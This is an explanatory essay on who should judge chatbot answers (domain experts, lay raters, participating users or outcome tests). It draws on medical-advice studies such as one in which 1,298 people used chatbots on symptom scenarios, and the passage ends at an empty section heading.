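# Lay Users or Domain Experts as Judges of Chatbot Answers: Validity, Cost and Coverage

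## Who can judge a chatbot's answer, and in what ways

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions in free prose, and most of the questions they get have no answer key, so companies and researchers have people judge the answers. Some judges are specialists in the subject, such as physicians who read medical advice or dietitians who read meal plans, and others have no training in it. The two groups often disagree about the same answer, and an hour of a physician's time costs much more than an hour of a crowd worker's, so anyone planning an evaluation has to choose which kind of judge to use.

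### One answer, four verdicts

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 common health questions to four public chatbots in late 2024. One question was what to do if a child is constipated, with no age given. GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, replied with tips that included water or a small amount of diluted fruit juice, and its reply used the words "your baby". The physician who reviewed the reply objected that infants under six months should not have water. Water can disturb the balance of salts in their blood and kill them.

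That verdict came from a physician, and no one else has judged the answer. The question came from a search engine's list of popular queries, so no parent was waiting for the reply. But three other people could have judged the answer.

A lay rater who works through a batch of such replies for a small fee would probably give this one a high mark, since it is polite and orderly and sounds like ordinary good sense. This is a guess, though a fairly safe one. When ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' medical answers for *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), the lay ratings were uniformly favourable and hardly separated one model from another. (The ten were mostly young Europeans, so the result is a hint and no more.)

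Of the three, only the parent who asked knows how old the child is. If the child is six, the advice is harmless, and the parent can report whether it was clear and whether it helped. If the child is six weeks old, the advice is dangerous, but the parent has no reason to think that the child's age matters.

Finally, a researcher could record what the parent did next, such as giving the baby a bottle of water or calling a pediatrician, instead of collecting opinions.

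The physician in this example is a *domain expert*, someone trained in the subject of the answer. A *lay rater*, paid or unpaid, judges answers without such training. Both are *outside raters*, who judge answers to someone else's question. The parent is a *participating user*, who judges the answer to their own question. The researcher runs an *outcome test*, a study that measures what people decide or achieve with a chatbot instead of asking them to rate it.

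A judge can be both a domain expert and a participating user, as doctors are when they ask a chatbot medical questions. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where licensed clinicians type in their own medical questions, see answers from two models and pick the better one. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes there. Most crowd workers are neither experts nor users in this sense. They have no training in the subject and did not ask the question themselves, so calling their verdicts "user feedback" is hard to justify.

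People with the same training can judge a chatbot's answer differently depending on whether they asked the question themselves. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, had 46 students chat with four chatbots and judge the conversations, while eight other students from the same university, 32 crowd workers and three chatbot developers judged the transcripts. On whether a chatbot contradicted itself, the outside students' judgments were closest to those of the crowd workers, who had also only read the transcripts, rather than to those of the students who had chatted. The developers' judgments differed most from the other groups' on many measures. Their expertise is in chatbots, so they would be lay raters of answers about constipation.

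The term "lay user" also needs careful definition. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared registered dietitians and mathematics teachers with lay users, all of whom had seen a dietitian or had a tutor themselves. These people know what it is like to need the service, which a randomly chosen crowd worker may not.

Outcome tests can give a different picture from the same users' ratings. In the healthcare experiment of *Directional AI Advice* (2026), 84 percent of the chatbot users who answered a survey rated the chatbot very helpful, but access to it made no material difference to whether patients followed their physicians' recommendations. Some studies follow people over time without testing outcomes. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 people describe their symptoms to a Google chatbot and asked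 them two weeks later for any diagnosis from a clinician; 1,228 reported one. These diagnoses provide a firmer check on the chatbot's suggestions than opinion does, but they do not show what the participants did with those suggestions.

### The forms a judgment takes

The same person can deliver a verdict in several forms, and each form makes a different demand on them.

A *score on a scale*, usually from one to five, requires the judge to compare the answer with a standard they have in mind. Draelos and colleagues used such a scale and also asked whether each reply was acceptable or problematic. They defined an acceptable reply as one as good as what a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write. Even a careful lay rater cannot apply that standard, because they do not know what such a physician would write.

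A mean score can hide a rare and serious fault. The physicians gave GPT-4o's replies a mean score of 3.75, well above the 3.38 they gave Meta's Llama. Yet they marked 13.5 percent of GPT-4o's replies as unsafe and 13.1 percent of Llama's, nearly the same share. Only the issue tags they attached to problematic replies showed this. Developers have long since replaced these models, but the problem with mean scores can affect any model.

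In a *pairwise comparison* the judge decides which of two answers is better. This is less work, since nobody has to settle what a "three" means. The price is that the verdict is purely relative: if both replies recommend water for a newborn, one of them still wins. (The clinicians on MedArena can also answer "tie" or "neither", which partly repairs this.) To turn many such choices into a ranking, Wu and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a hidden strength *s* and assumes that

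P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

If two chatbots are equally strong, each wins half the time. As chatbot A's lead in strength over chatbot B grows, A's chance of winning approaches 100%. A computer then finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes.

Finch and colleagues found that the measured gap between two chatbots varied less between groups of judges when the judges gave scores than when they picked winners, even though picking a winner is the simpler task. The evidence is thin because the judges were only three developers and eight outside students, but it is a reason not to assume that pairwise votes from one panel would match those from another.

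A *rubric* is a written list of criteria against which a judge scores an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines it as a set of criteria attached to a particular question. Who can apply the criteria depends heavily on how narrow each one is. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score each quality separately, and atomic rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. Only someone with medical knowledge can apply the criterion "Gives safe advice about fluids", but any careful reader can check "States that infants under six months should not have water", and so can a *model judge*, a language model that grades answers in place of a person.

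Most of the expertise in an atomic rubric goes into writing it, and what it asks for depends on who writes it. One dietitian interviewed by Szymanski and colleagues said a good answer about breakfast cereal should recommend cereals with less than 20 percent of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10 percent of the daily value of fiber and of protein. A lay user wanted the answer to include every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. Both requests are sensible, and an answer could satisfy either one while failing the other.

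A rubric also catches only the faults its author thought of. Draelos and colleagues make this criticism of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, which penalizes unsafe content only if clinicians listed it beforehand for that question. They point out that there are endless ways to give bad medical advice.

In a *free comment*, a judge can describe a danger that no scale or checklist provided for, as the physician did with the water. But most judges write nothing, and someone has to read and sort what the others write. Clinicians on MedArena gave a reason for 153 of their 1,571 votes, just under a tenth. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy, so a domain expert's vote doesn't necessarily reflect whether the answer is correct.

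### Validity, reliability and coverage

*Validity* is the degree to which a judgment measures what people take it to measure. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) reports interviews with people in urban India about chatbots' medical advice. Participants expected a consultation to end in an intervention. Several argued that without a prescription the encounter had no value, and one called a chatbot "too passive". Their verdicts are good evidence of what they will accept from a chatbot, but almost no evidence of whether the advice was medically sound. Because the same judgments can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another, it makes little sense to call a panel valid without naming the quality it is judging.

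*Reliability* is the degree to which judgments agree when the same rater repeats them or different raters make them. Training does not guarantee it. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, clinicians rated replies that health workers had written with and without help from a language model. The clinicians agreed less on safety than on the other qualities, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.44 and 0.50 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is complete agreement). The researchers suggest that clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate and how much precautionary language they expect. Agreement does not guarantee validity either, since ten lay raters could all wrongly approve of giving water to a newborn.

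*Coverage* is the range of questions, languages, situations and people that an evaluation includes. When hours of work are limited, broader coverage leaves less time for checking reliability. Draelos and colleagues had four replies to each of 222 questions, 888 in all, and a fixed amount of physicians' time. They had one physician judge the replies to each question so that they could cover internal medicine, women's health and pediatrics, including 37 questions about newborns and infants. As a result, nobody can tell how often a second physician would have disagreed. The set was still limited to single questions seeking advice, with no conversation before or after.

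### From cheap labels to training material

Well before chatbots, researchers asked untrained strangers to label the data used to build and test language software. For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for very small jobs, and paid two dollars for 7,000 ratings of the emotions in news headlines. On average, the pooled ratings of four workers matched the quality of one expert's, although for fear even ten workers fell short. In another task, on the meaning of the word "president" in a sentence, workers voted nine to one against an expert label that was wrong. Results like these made crowd labor respectable. But the tasks required little more than competent reading of English, so the results are weak evidence that lay people can judge answers about pediatrics.

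In *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, Callison-Burch (2009) spent $9.75 on crowd workers to rank machine translations that "experts" had already ranked. The experts were computational linguists who built translation systems.

Developers then began to use such verdicts to shape their systems as well as to measure them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper behind the method that made ChatGPT possible, describes how OpenAI hired labelers to rank a model's outputs from best to worse. The labelers wrote some of the prompts, and others came from users of OpenAI's service. Developers train a second model on the rankings to predict which output people will prefer. They then use its predictions as a reward, adjusting the chatbot to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer.

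Since 2023, the public has also been able to vote on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two models and choose between the answers. Specialists followed in 2025. MedArena opened to clinicians in March, and HealthBench was released the same year with criteria from clinicians. PRBench, also released that year, uses criteria from professional standards in fields such as law and finance.

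Chen and colleagues trace how rubrics of this kind, like the crowd rankings before them, moved from grading into training, where they supply a reward in subjects where no program can check whether an answer is right. Verdicts from the wrong judges therefore mislead the people who read a published score, and if the same verdicts are used in training, the mistake also reaches everyone who later uses the chatbot, most of whom will never hear of the evaluation. For instance, rewarding the preferences of the Indian participants would push the model toward prescribing something whether or not the patient needed it. Because a model cannot learn much from judges who like everything, ratings like those of the ten laypeople in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* would do less harm but also little good.

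## Deciding whose judgment is needed: the case for ordinary users

Most people's first instinct is that experts should judge a chatbot's answers, because they know the most. The case for ordinary users starts from the reader of the answer instead:

1. An answer is worth what it does for the person who reads it.
2. That person differs from an expert in knowledge, situation and stake.
3. A lay judge shares more of these with the reader than an expert does.
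4. So a lay judge's verdict is the better measure of the answer's worth.

The *evaluator–user gap* consists of the differences in step 2 between the person who judges an answer and the people who will rely on it. They can differ in knowledge of the subject, in situation (circumstances such as age, illness and debt), and in stake, which is what someone stands to gain or lose by following the answer. The parent of the constipated child knew little about the subject but was living in the situation and had a direct stake in the answer.

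Step 1 is mostly sound. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) starts from the same idea, that a system's usefulness to its users matters more than usefulness as others define it. In one of its experiments, people solved crosswords with help from several language models and rated one of them, TextDavinci, as clearly more helpful than the rest. Yet it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and on another they did worse with it. The researchers suspect that people mistook fluent, confident errors for help. Step 4 goes wrong by treating a reader's opinion of an answer as the same thing as its effect on them, when the two can differ. Even someone who has a lot in common with other users may not be able to judge that effect without a separate measurement.

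### Knowledge

When an answer skips a step, an expert supplies it from memory and may never notice it was missing, while a novice gets stuck.

Experts also find it hard to guess where novices will get stuck. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, had 131 students go through the same 40 trivia questions three times. After answering each question, the students learned the right answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. As they learned the answers, their estimates became less accurate on average, and they got worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. At first, students could use their own struggle with a question as a clue to its difficulty, but they lost that clue once every answer came easily. This would explain why warning people about the bias or paying them to avoid it did not help in earlier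 experiments that Tullis and Feder cite. Telling a physician to "think like a patient" doesn't restore the clue either.

Even people who write for the public for a living have trouble predicting what readers will find difficult. For *Expert judgements versus reader feedback* (1996), fifteen technical writers marked the problems they expected readers to have with a public information brochure, and the researchers then tested it with thirty readers from its target audience. The writers predicted only a small share of the readers' problems, marked many that the readers did not raise, and agreed little with one another. The study covered only one brochure, but physicians have less practice at predicting such problems than technical writers do. Most of the physicians interviewed for *Greek medical professionals approaches and understanding of health literacy* admitted that they may have misjudged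 how much a patient understood, commonly by overestimating it. *Beliefs about Vaccinations* cites an experiment by Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl in which laypeople learned less when experts overestimated what they already knew.

Lay judges therefore have an advantage in finding out whether an answer confuses people, but they can lose it as they learn about the topic. In Tullis and Feder's experiment, the students who became worse at judging what novices know had learned the answers earlier in the same session. A lay rater who has just read four replies about infant constipation is no longer quite a novice either, so it would be prudent to show each rater only one answer to a question when testing clarity.

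A separate question is whether lay people, left to themselves, would ask for different things from an answer than experts would. Szymanski and colleagues studied this early, using chatbot answers from 2024. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users, five for each field, wrote criteria for three tasks in their field, such as giving dietary advice to a woman with Crohn's disease or a hint to a student stuck on an equation. They spent about ten minutes on each task before seeing any answer, then about fifteen minutes revising their criteria while looking at three chatbots' answers. Five language models went through the same two stages.

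The researchers sorted the criteria by topic. Lay users wrote none about diet safety, balanced diets, mathematical concepts or mathematical language, all of which both the experts and the models covered. Only dietitians wrote criteria about praising the person asking, and only models wrote criteria about tailoring mathematics answers to the student. The experts or the models also covered every topic the lay users raised. But before anyone had seen an answer, lay users in both fields had written criteria about visual formatting, and no dietitian or teacher had done so at that stage.

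Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay users care more than experts about whether an answer is understandable. Their counts support this in mathematics but only partly in nutrition, where the dietitians, after seeing the chatbots' answers, wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about understandability, against 1.8 for the lay users. One dietitian wanted the term "glycemic index" left out, while a criterion from one of the models required the answer to explain how the index relates to refined grains. Dietitians regularly explain food to clients, so they may be better stand-ins for lay readers than most experts. But each group had only five people, so one dietitian who wrote many criteria could have raised the average a good deal. The researchers also did not test whether anyone's criteria lead to better evaluations.

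One lay user wanted the advice on Crohn's disease to include a basic definition of the disease. The woman in the task already had it and may well have known what it was. The lay user's knowledge was probably closer to hers than a dietitian's would be, but the lay user was not in her situation.

### Situation

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues use the term *User Welfare Safety* for how safe advice is for a particular person who acts on it, given that person's circumstances and vulnerabilities. In their example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and a chatbot recommends a moderate calorie deficit with at least 1,200 calories a day. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

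To measure the difference, the researchers drew on Reddit posts to compile six questions on each of eight themes in health and personal finance, worded so that anyone could ask them. People with professional experience in the two fields invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and described each one by 14 facts, such as income and debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the bare questions. A model judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored the same answers for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for each client. The mean scores of the three chatbots fell in these ranges:

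| Advice | Judge knows nothing about the user | Low-vulnerability user | Medium-vulnerability user | High-vulnerability user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |
| Finance | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |

On the researchers' scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. The researchers did not check the model judge against human experts, and they trust the direction of the effect more than its size. That seems right, because a profile full of debt, illness and isolation also leads a judge to look for danger, which may explain part of the drop.

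Real users might mention the important facts themselves, so a second experiment added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about the users.

In the same experiment, for each theme, 100 regular chatbot users ranked the 14 facts by how likely they would be to mention them, and ten professionals ranked them by their importance for safe advice. The two groups' top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance, compared with about 1.8 expected by chance. Ordinary people seem to know fairly well which facts about them matter, at least when they have a list in front of them, which they don't when they type a question to a chatbot.

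This supports the case for lay judges less than it might seem to. The judge needed information about the user, which a lay rater reading a stranger's question lacks just as a physician does. Once someone writes down the user's circumstances, a physician can probably use them better than a lay rater can, because seeing why a baby's age changes the advice about water takes medical knowledge.

Lay raters make some use of written details about a user's circumstances. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers compared pairs of answers with and without invented details about the person asking, such as a child's age or a traveler's budget. Without the details, the workers preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 percent to 40. When both the workers and the chatbots had the details, GPT-4o won by 53 to 33. But when only the workers had them, Gemini still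 led by 51 to 41, so the winner changed mainly because the chatbots wrote different answers. When only the workers were given the details, agreement among them rose by three to five percentage points, which could be due to chance. Both human and model judges cited style less often as a reason for their choices when they had the details.

Judging on behalf of someone else is also hard. Annotators for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had to compare answers about computer code from the viewpoint of a user unlike themselves. They called the task exhausting, and several admitted to skimming long answers and relying on rules of thumb. Crowd workers in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) often failed to predict the preferences of people described to them. Outside readers in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) also struggled to label the emotions in posts. Their agreement with the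 writers' own labels ranged from a kappa of 0, which is no better than chance, to 0.45.

### Stake

A rater loses nothing by approving bad advice. It is harder to say how much this changes the rater's judgment, and the closest evidence comes from studies of medical decisions.

*Citizen attitudes to non-treatment decision making*, a Norwegian survey, asked people about decisions to forgo treatment that could keep a patient alive. Respondents accepted such decisions more readily for themselves than for the patients in written cases. The researchers suggest that people are reluctant to take responsibility for a stranger's death, even in a hypothetical case. If so, an outside rater might prefer more cautious answers than the person asking would want. However, no respondent was facing the decision, so the survey shows only how people respond when they imagine having a stake in it.

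*Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* compared physicians, patients and healthy people. Physicians were considerably more reserved than the other two groups about therapies with marginal benefits, so healthy laypeople were closer to patients than the experts were, as step 3 predicts. But physicians were closer to patients on the importance of the physician's advice. About two thirds of patients, and nearly as many physicians, considered it decisive in choosing a therapy, compared with only 28 percent of healthy people. A panel of healthy laypeople might therefore mark an answer down for deferring to the doctor when most patients would be content with it.

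### Two objections

People often ask a question because they cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A patient interviewed for *Japanese cancer patient participation in and satisfaction with treatment-related decision-making* guessed that physicians know a hundred times as much about medicine as patients do. The patient thought it futile to judge between surgery and a combination of radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The patient's solution was to choose the right physician and let the physician decide.

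Experts get around this problem by asking questions they can already answer. Hyk, McCormick and colleagues (2025), in *From Queries to Criteria*, gave astronomers a chatbot that answers questions from the research literature. Nine of the eleven interviewed had tested it on things they knew, mostly in their own specialty. One complained that its wrong answers are hard to spot because it states them so confidently. Ordinary users can also test a chatbot on subjects they know, but they learn little that way about the answer they need.

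This objection has no good answer when lay judges assess correctness. A judge who resembles the reader also misses the errors the reader would miss, so the likeness that step 3 counts in the judge's favor becomes a defect. But the objection applies to little beyond correctness. The Japanese patient could not compare treatments and still looked into physicians' reputations and visited several of them. Readers also need more than a correct answer. According to *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, several studies have found that patients forget or do not understand 40 to 80 percent of what clinicians tell them, and only the patients can show which parts they understood and remembered.

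The second objection is that the lay judges are usually paid raters reading strangers' questions. These raters share the users' lack of knowledge but not their situation or their stake in the answer, so they resemble users only in the way that makes them miss errors.

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) shows that laypeople who chat with a chatbot and laypeople who only read the conversation can rate it quite differently. In 1,920 conversations, crowd workers chatted with one of four chatbots built to show empathy and then rated it. Other crowd workers read the conversations and rated the chatbots on the same qualities. For individual conversations, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.32 (1 would be a perfect match). The people who chatted were acting out emotional situations the researchers had assigned, and the mismatch could well be larger with people in real distress.

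Part of the mismatch, though, was noise. The paid readers barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was between 0.05 and 0.11), and ratings that noisy can't correlate strongly with anything. GPT-4's ratings of the same conversations had a correlation of 0.58 with those of the people who had chatted, so the text held more clues than the paid readers had used. Averaging the ratings for each chatbot removed much of the noise and raised the correlation between paid readers and chatters to 0.97, although the rank correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance. Paid readers may be good enough to tell a poor chatbot from a decent one, but their rating of a single conversation is a bad guide to how it went for the person in it.

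The obvious remedy is to let the person who asked the question judge the answer. But people's judgments can be inconsistent, although *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* treats them as always accurate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. A single vote is therefore weak evidence even of what that voter prefers. If the people who asked can't be reached, an evaluator can recruit others who have been in a similar position, as Szymanski and colleagues did with former clients of dietitians. Paid lay raters are still useful for testing whether an answer is clear, because that test depends mainly on their lack of knowledge.

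### A right to a say

Another defense of lay judgment is that users live with the results of an answer, so they are entitled to a say in what counts as a good one. This defense does not depend on how well they measure anything.

Medical ethics has a close parallel. *Responsibility and the limits of patient choice* considers the view, which it links to John Stuart Mill, that patients should choose their own treatment because the choice mainly concerns them. It argues that refusing treatment can create new health needs that other people have to meet. The same limit applies to chatbots, since advice about driving while on sedatives, for example, affects people who never asked for it.

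Within that limit, this defense holds against the first objection. A patient who cannot judge whether a drug works can still decide whether two more months of life are worth its side effects. Physicians and patients who disagree about marginal melanoma therapies may agree on every fact but value the extra time differently. Users can likewise reasonably decide how much detail they want or how blunt a warning should be. But wanting an unnecessary prescription, as some of the interviewees in urban India seemed to, does not make it good medicine.

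The right to judge also belongs to the users themselves. Crowd workers have no such right to judge the answer to someone else's question, and a panel of them can represent users only as far as it resembles them.

Step 4 therefore does not hold in general, and each kind of claim needs its own judge:

| Claim | Judge it needs | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it correct?" | Domain expert | The asker's circumstances, wherever the right answer depends on them |
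| "Is it understandable?" | Someone without training in the subject, whether the asker or a paid lay rater | A first look at the answer, and a task that reveals misunderstanding |
| "Do people like it?" | Participating users | Their own question, and enough votes to average out changes of mind |
| "Does it help?" | No rater; an outcome test | People who have the problem, and a record of what they decide or achieve |

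## Deciding whether to have people rate answers or act on them

People often consult a chatbot to help them make a decision. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41 percent said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. The chatbot helps these people if they make a better decision than they would have made without it.

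Rating a chatbot's reply tests only one step of a longer process. The person describes the problem, the chatbot replies, the person interprets the reply, and then they act. Useful information can be lost at every step. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant, playing a patient with gallstones, who asked a chatbot about the pain but left out its location, severity and frequency. A physician grading the reply would see only what the participant had typed. A vague reply to a vague question may deserve a decent grade, but the grade would not show that the chatbot never got the facts it needed. A lay rater would have the same problem, and neither rater would find out what the participant did next.

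Users who take part know what they did next, but usually not whether it was right. In the same experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than people without a chatbot to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. Yet they had been no better at choosing care and worse at working out what might be wrong. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) describes a similar mismatch with assistants that look things up before answering. People were most accurate with the two larger of three models, but in most respects did not rate them above the smallest.

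### The experiment with 1,298 people

Bean and colleagues studied whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the best next step in each. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Their combined lists became the answer key for conditions.

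One scenario describes a 20-year-old student who gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Like the others, it includes irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and asked each to imagine themselves in up to two scenarios. They randomly assigned participants either to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a next step and named every condition they thought relevant. A next step counted as correct if it matched the doctors' choice, and a list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the key.

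Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group, which had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If about a third of the chatbot users succeeded, a little under half of the control group did. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3 percent of cases and people in about 43 percent, with no significant difference between those with and without a chatbot. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

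The drop from 94.9 to 34.5 percent probably exaggerates how much worse the users did. One match was enough and wrong guesses weren't penalized, which favors long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller for the next step, where everybody had to settle on one answer. The comparison with the control group is fairer, because both groups are people scored the same way. It is also closer to the choice a sick person has, since they don't have a doctor's summary of their case to paste into a chatbot.

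### Where the answers got lost

The conversations show roughly how much dropped out before the chatbot's reply and how much after it:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

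Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest anything else.

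The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two participants had the cinema scenario, in which the student has bleeding around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) printed the other exchange, in which GPT-4o said it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested "resting in a dark, quiet room". Only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A physician grading the bad reply would probably have noticed the error, because those three symptoms together are a warning sign even without the sudden onset.

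Participants then left roughly half of the relevant suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. One explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". A grader who saw the correct condition in a reply would have given the model credit for it even when the participant never used it.

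Unlike the experiment in *Directional AI Advice*, this one did not measure what people do in real life, and ticking "ambulance" on a form is much easier than calling one.

Changing how people and models exchange information can prevent some of these losses. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned people with real symptoms to five versions of their chatbot. Users led the conversation in one version, while in the other four the chatbot had to ask for more information before giving its final diagnosis. Those four were about 28 percent more accurate on average, with a case counted as accurate if the clinician's diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. Asking questions helps with what users leave out, but the figure measures the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not how users interpreted it.

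*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which participants did not have to type questions. Before responding, 1,338 people saw an AI system's answer, its confidence and an explanation, while 283 others worked alone. On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer did better than both the people working alone and the AI. On one task, they scored 91 percent, compared with 88 percent for people working alone and 84 percent for the AI. But on all 23 items that the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than those who had not. When the answer is displayed, people don't have to describe the case, but they still have to decide when to believe the AI.

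Training in the subject also seems to help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model got the top diagnosis right 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. An outcome test on medical students would therefore poorly predict how much the same model helps the public.

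### Evidence from newer models

Bean and colleagues tested three models from 2024, and the developers have since released better ones. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. The closest study is a trial with 6,360 participants that Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* and completed in July 2025. According to a copy of the registration hosted by Veeva, a clinical software company, participants answered a medical question unaided and then again after consulting either DeepSeek or a search engine. The results do not seem to have appeared yet.

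Recent tests of models alone have had mixed results. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*. The best model chose the right level of care 74 percent of the time, and newer models were not more accurate overall. *CARE-Bench* cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended too little care in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have managed at home. It also reproduces a ChatGPT-5.5 reply from May 2026 that contains relevant medical information but gives mixed signals about what to do.

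These tests still start from a case that somebody has already written up. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls what they miss the "preformulation gap", the difference between a patient's vague or minimized complaint and a description that a clinician could use. A model that asks good questions can narrow this gap, so current chatbots may well do better with users than those of 2024 did, and the 34.5 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for them. Testing with users is still necessary, because a model's score on a written case is weak evidence of how well it gets the relevant details from a patient.

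### Exam questions with a person in between

Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam scores would have predicted their results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

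Part of that mismatch could arise because the exam questions differed from the scenarios. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, avoided this by giving people the exam questions themselves. They took 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. They then collected 7,336 conversations, in each of which a paid participant tried to answer one question with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants in the main study earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked.

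People using GPT-4o did better on the mathematics questions than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People using Llama did no worse than Llama alone, partly because they noticed some of its mistakes. The average gap between the two models was 25 percentage points when they worked alone. It shrank to nine points when people used them, and to five when people had first tried the question themselves. Anyone choosing a model by its exam score would have overestimated how much users gain from the stronger one.

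The model's accuracy on a question also predicted its users' accuracy only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if users had done as well as the model. Only 34 percent of conversations followed the pattern assumed in exam-style testing, in which the user passes on the question nearly word for word, the model answers and the user submits that answer.

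To locate the errors, the researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone but that a user got wrong with its help. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36 percent of these conversations. In the rest it had given a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the user had asked something ambiguous or left out a number. Most of the errors therefore arose before the user had a correct answer to accept or reject, whereas in the medical experiment a large share arose afterward. The format may explain the difference, because a user with four answer options can match a reply to one of them, while a lay person given two or three possible illnesses has little basis for choosing between them.

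An evaluator who can't afford to recruit users can still improve the test by letting the models answer in ordinary prose. When Chang and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, the scores differed from the users' results by an average of 21 points. The difference fell to 10 points when the models answered in prose.

### The same question from different accounts

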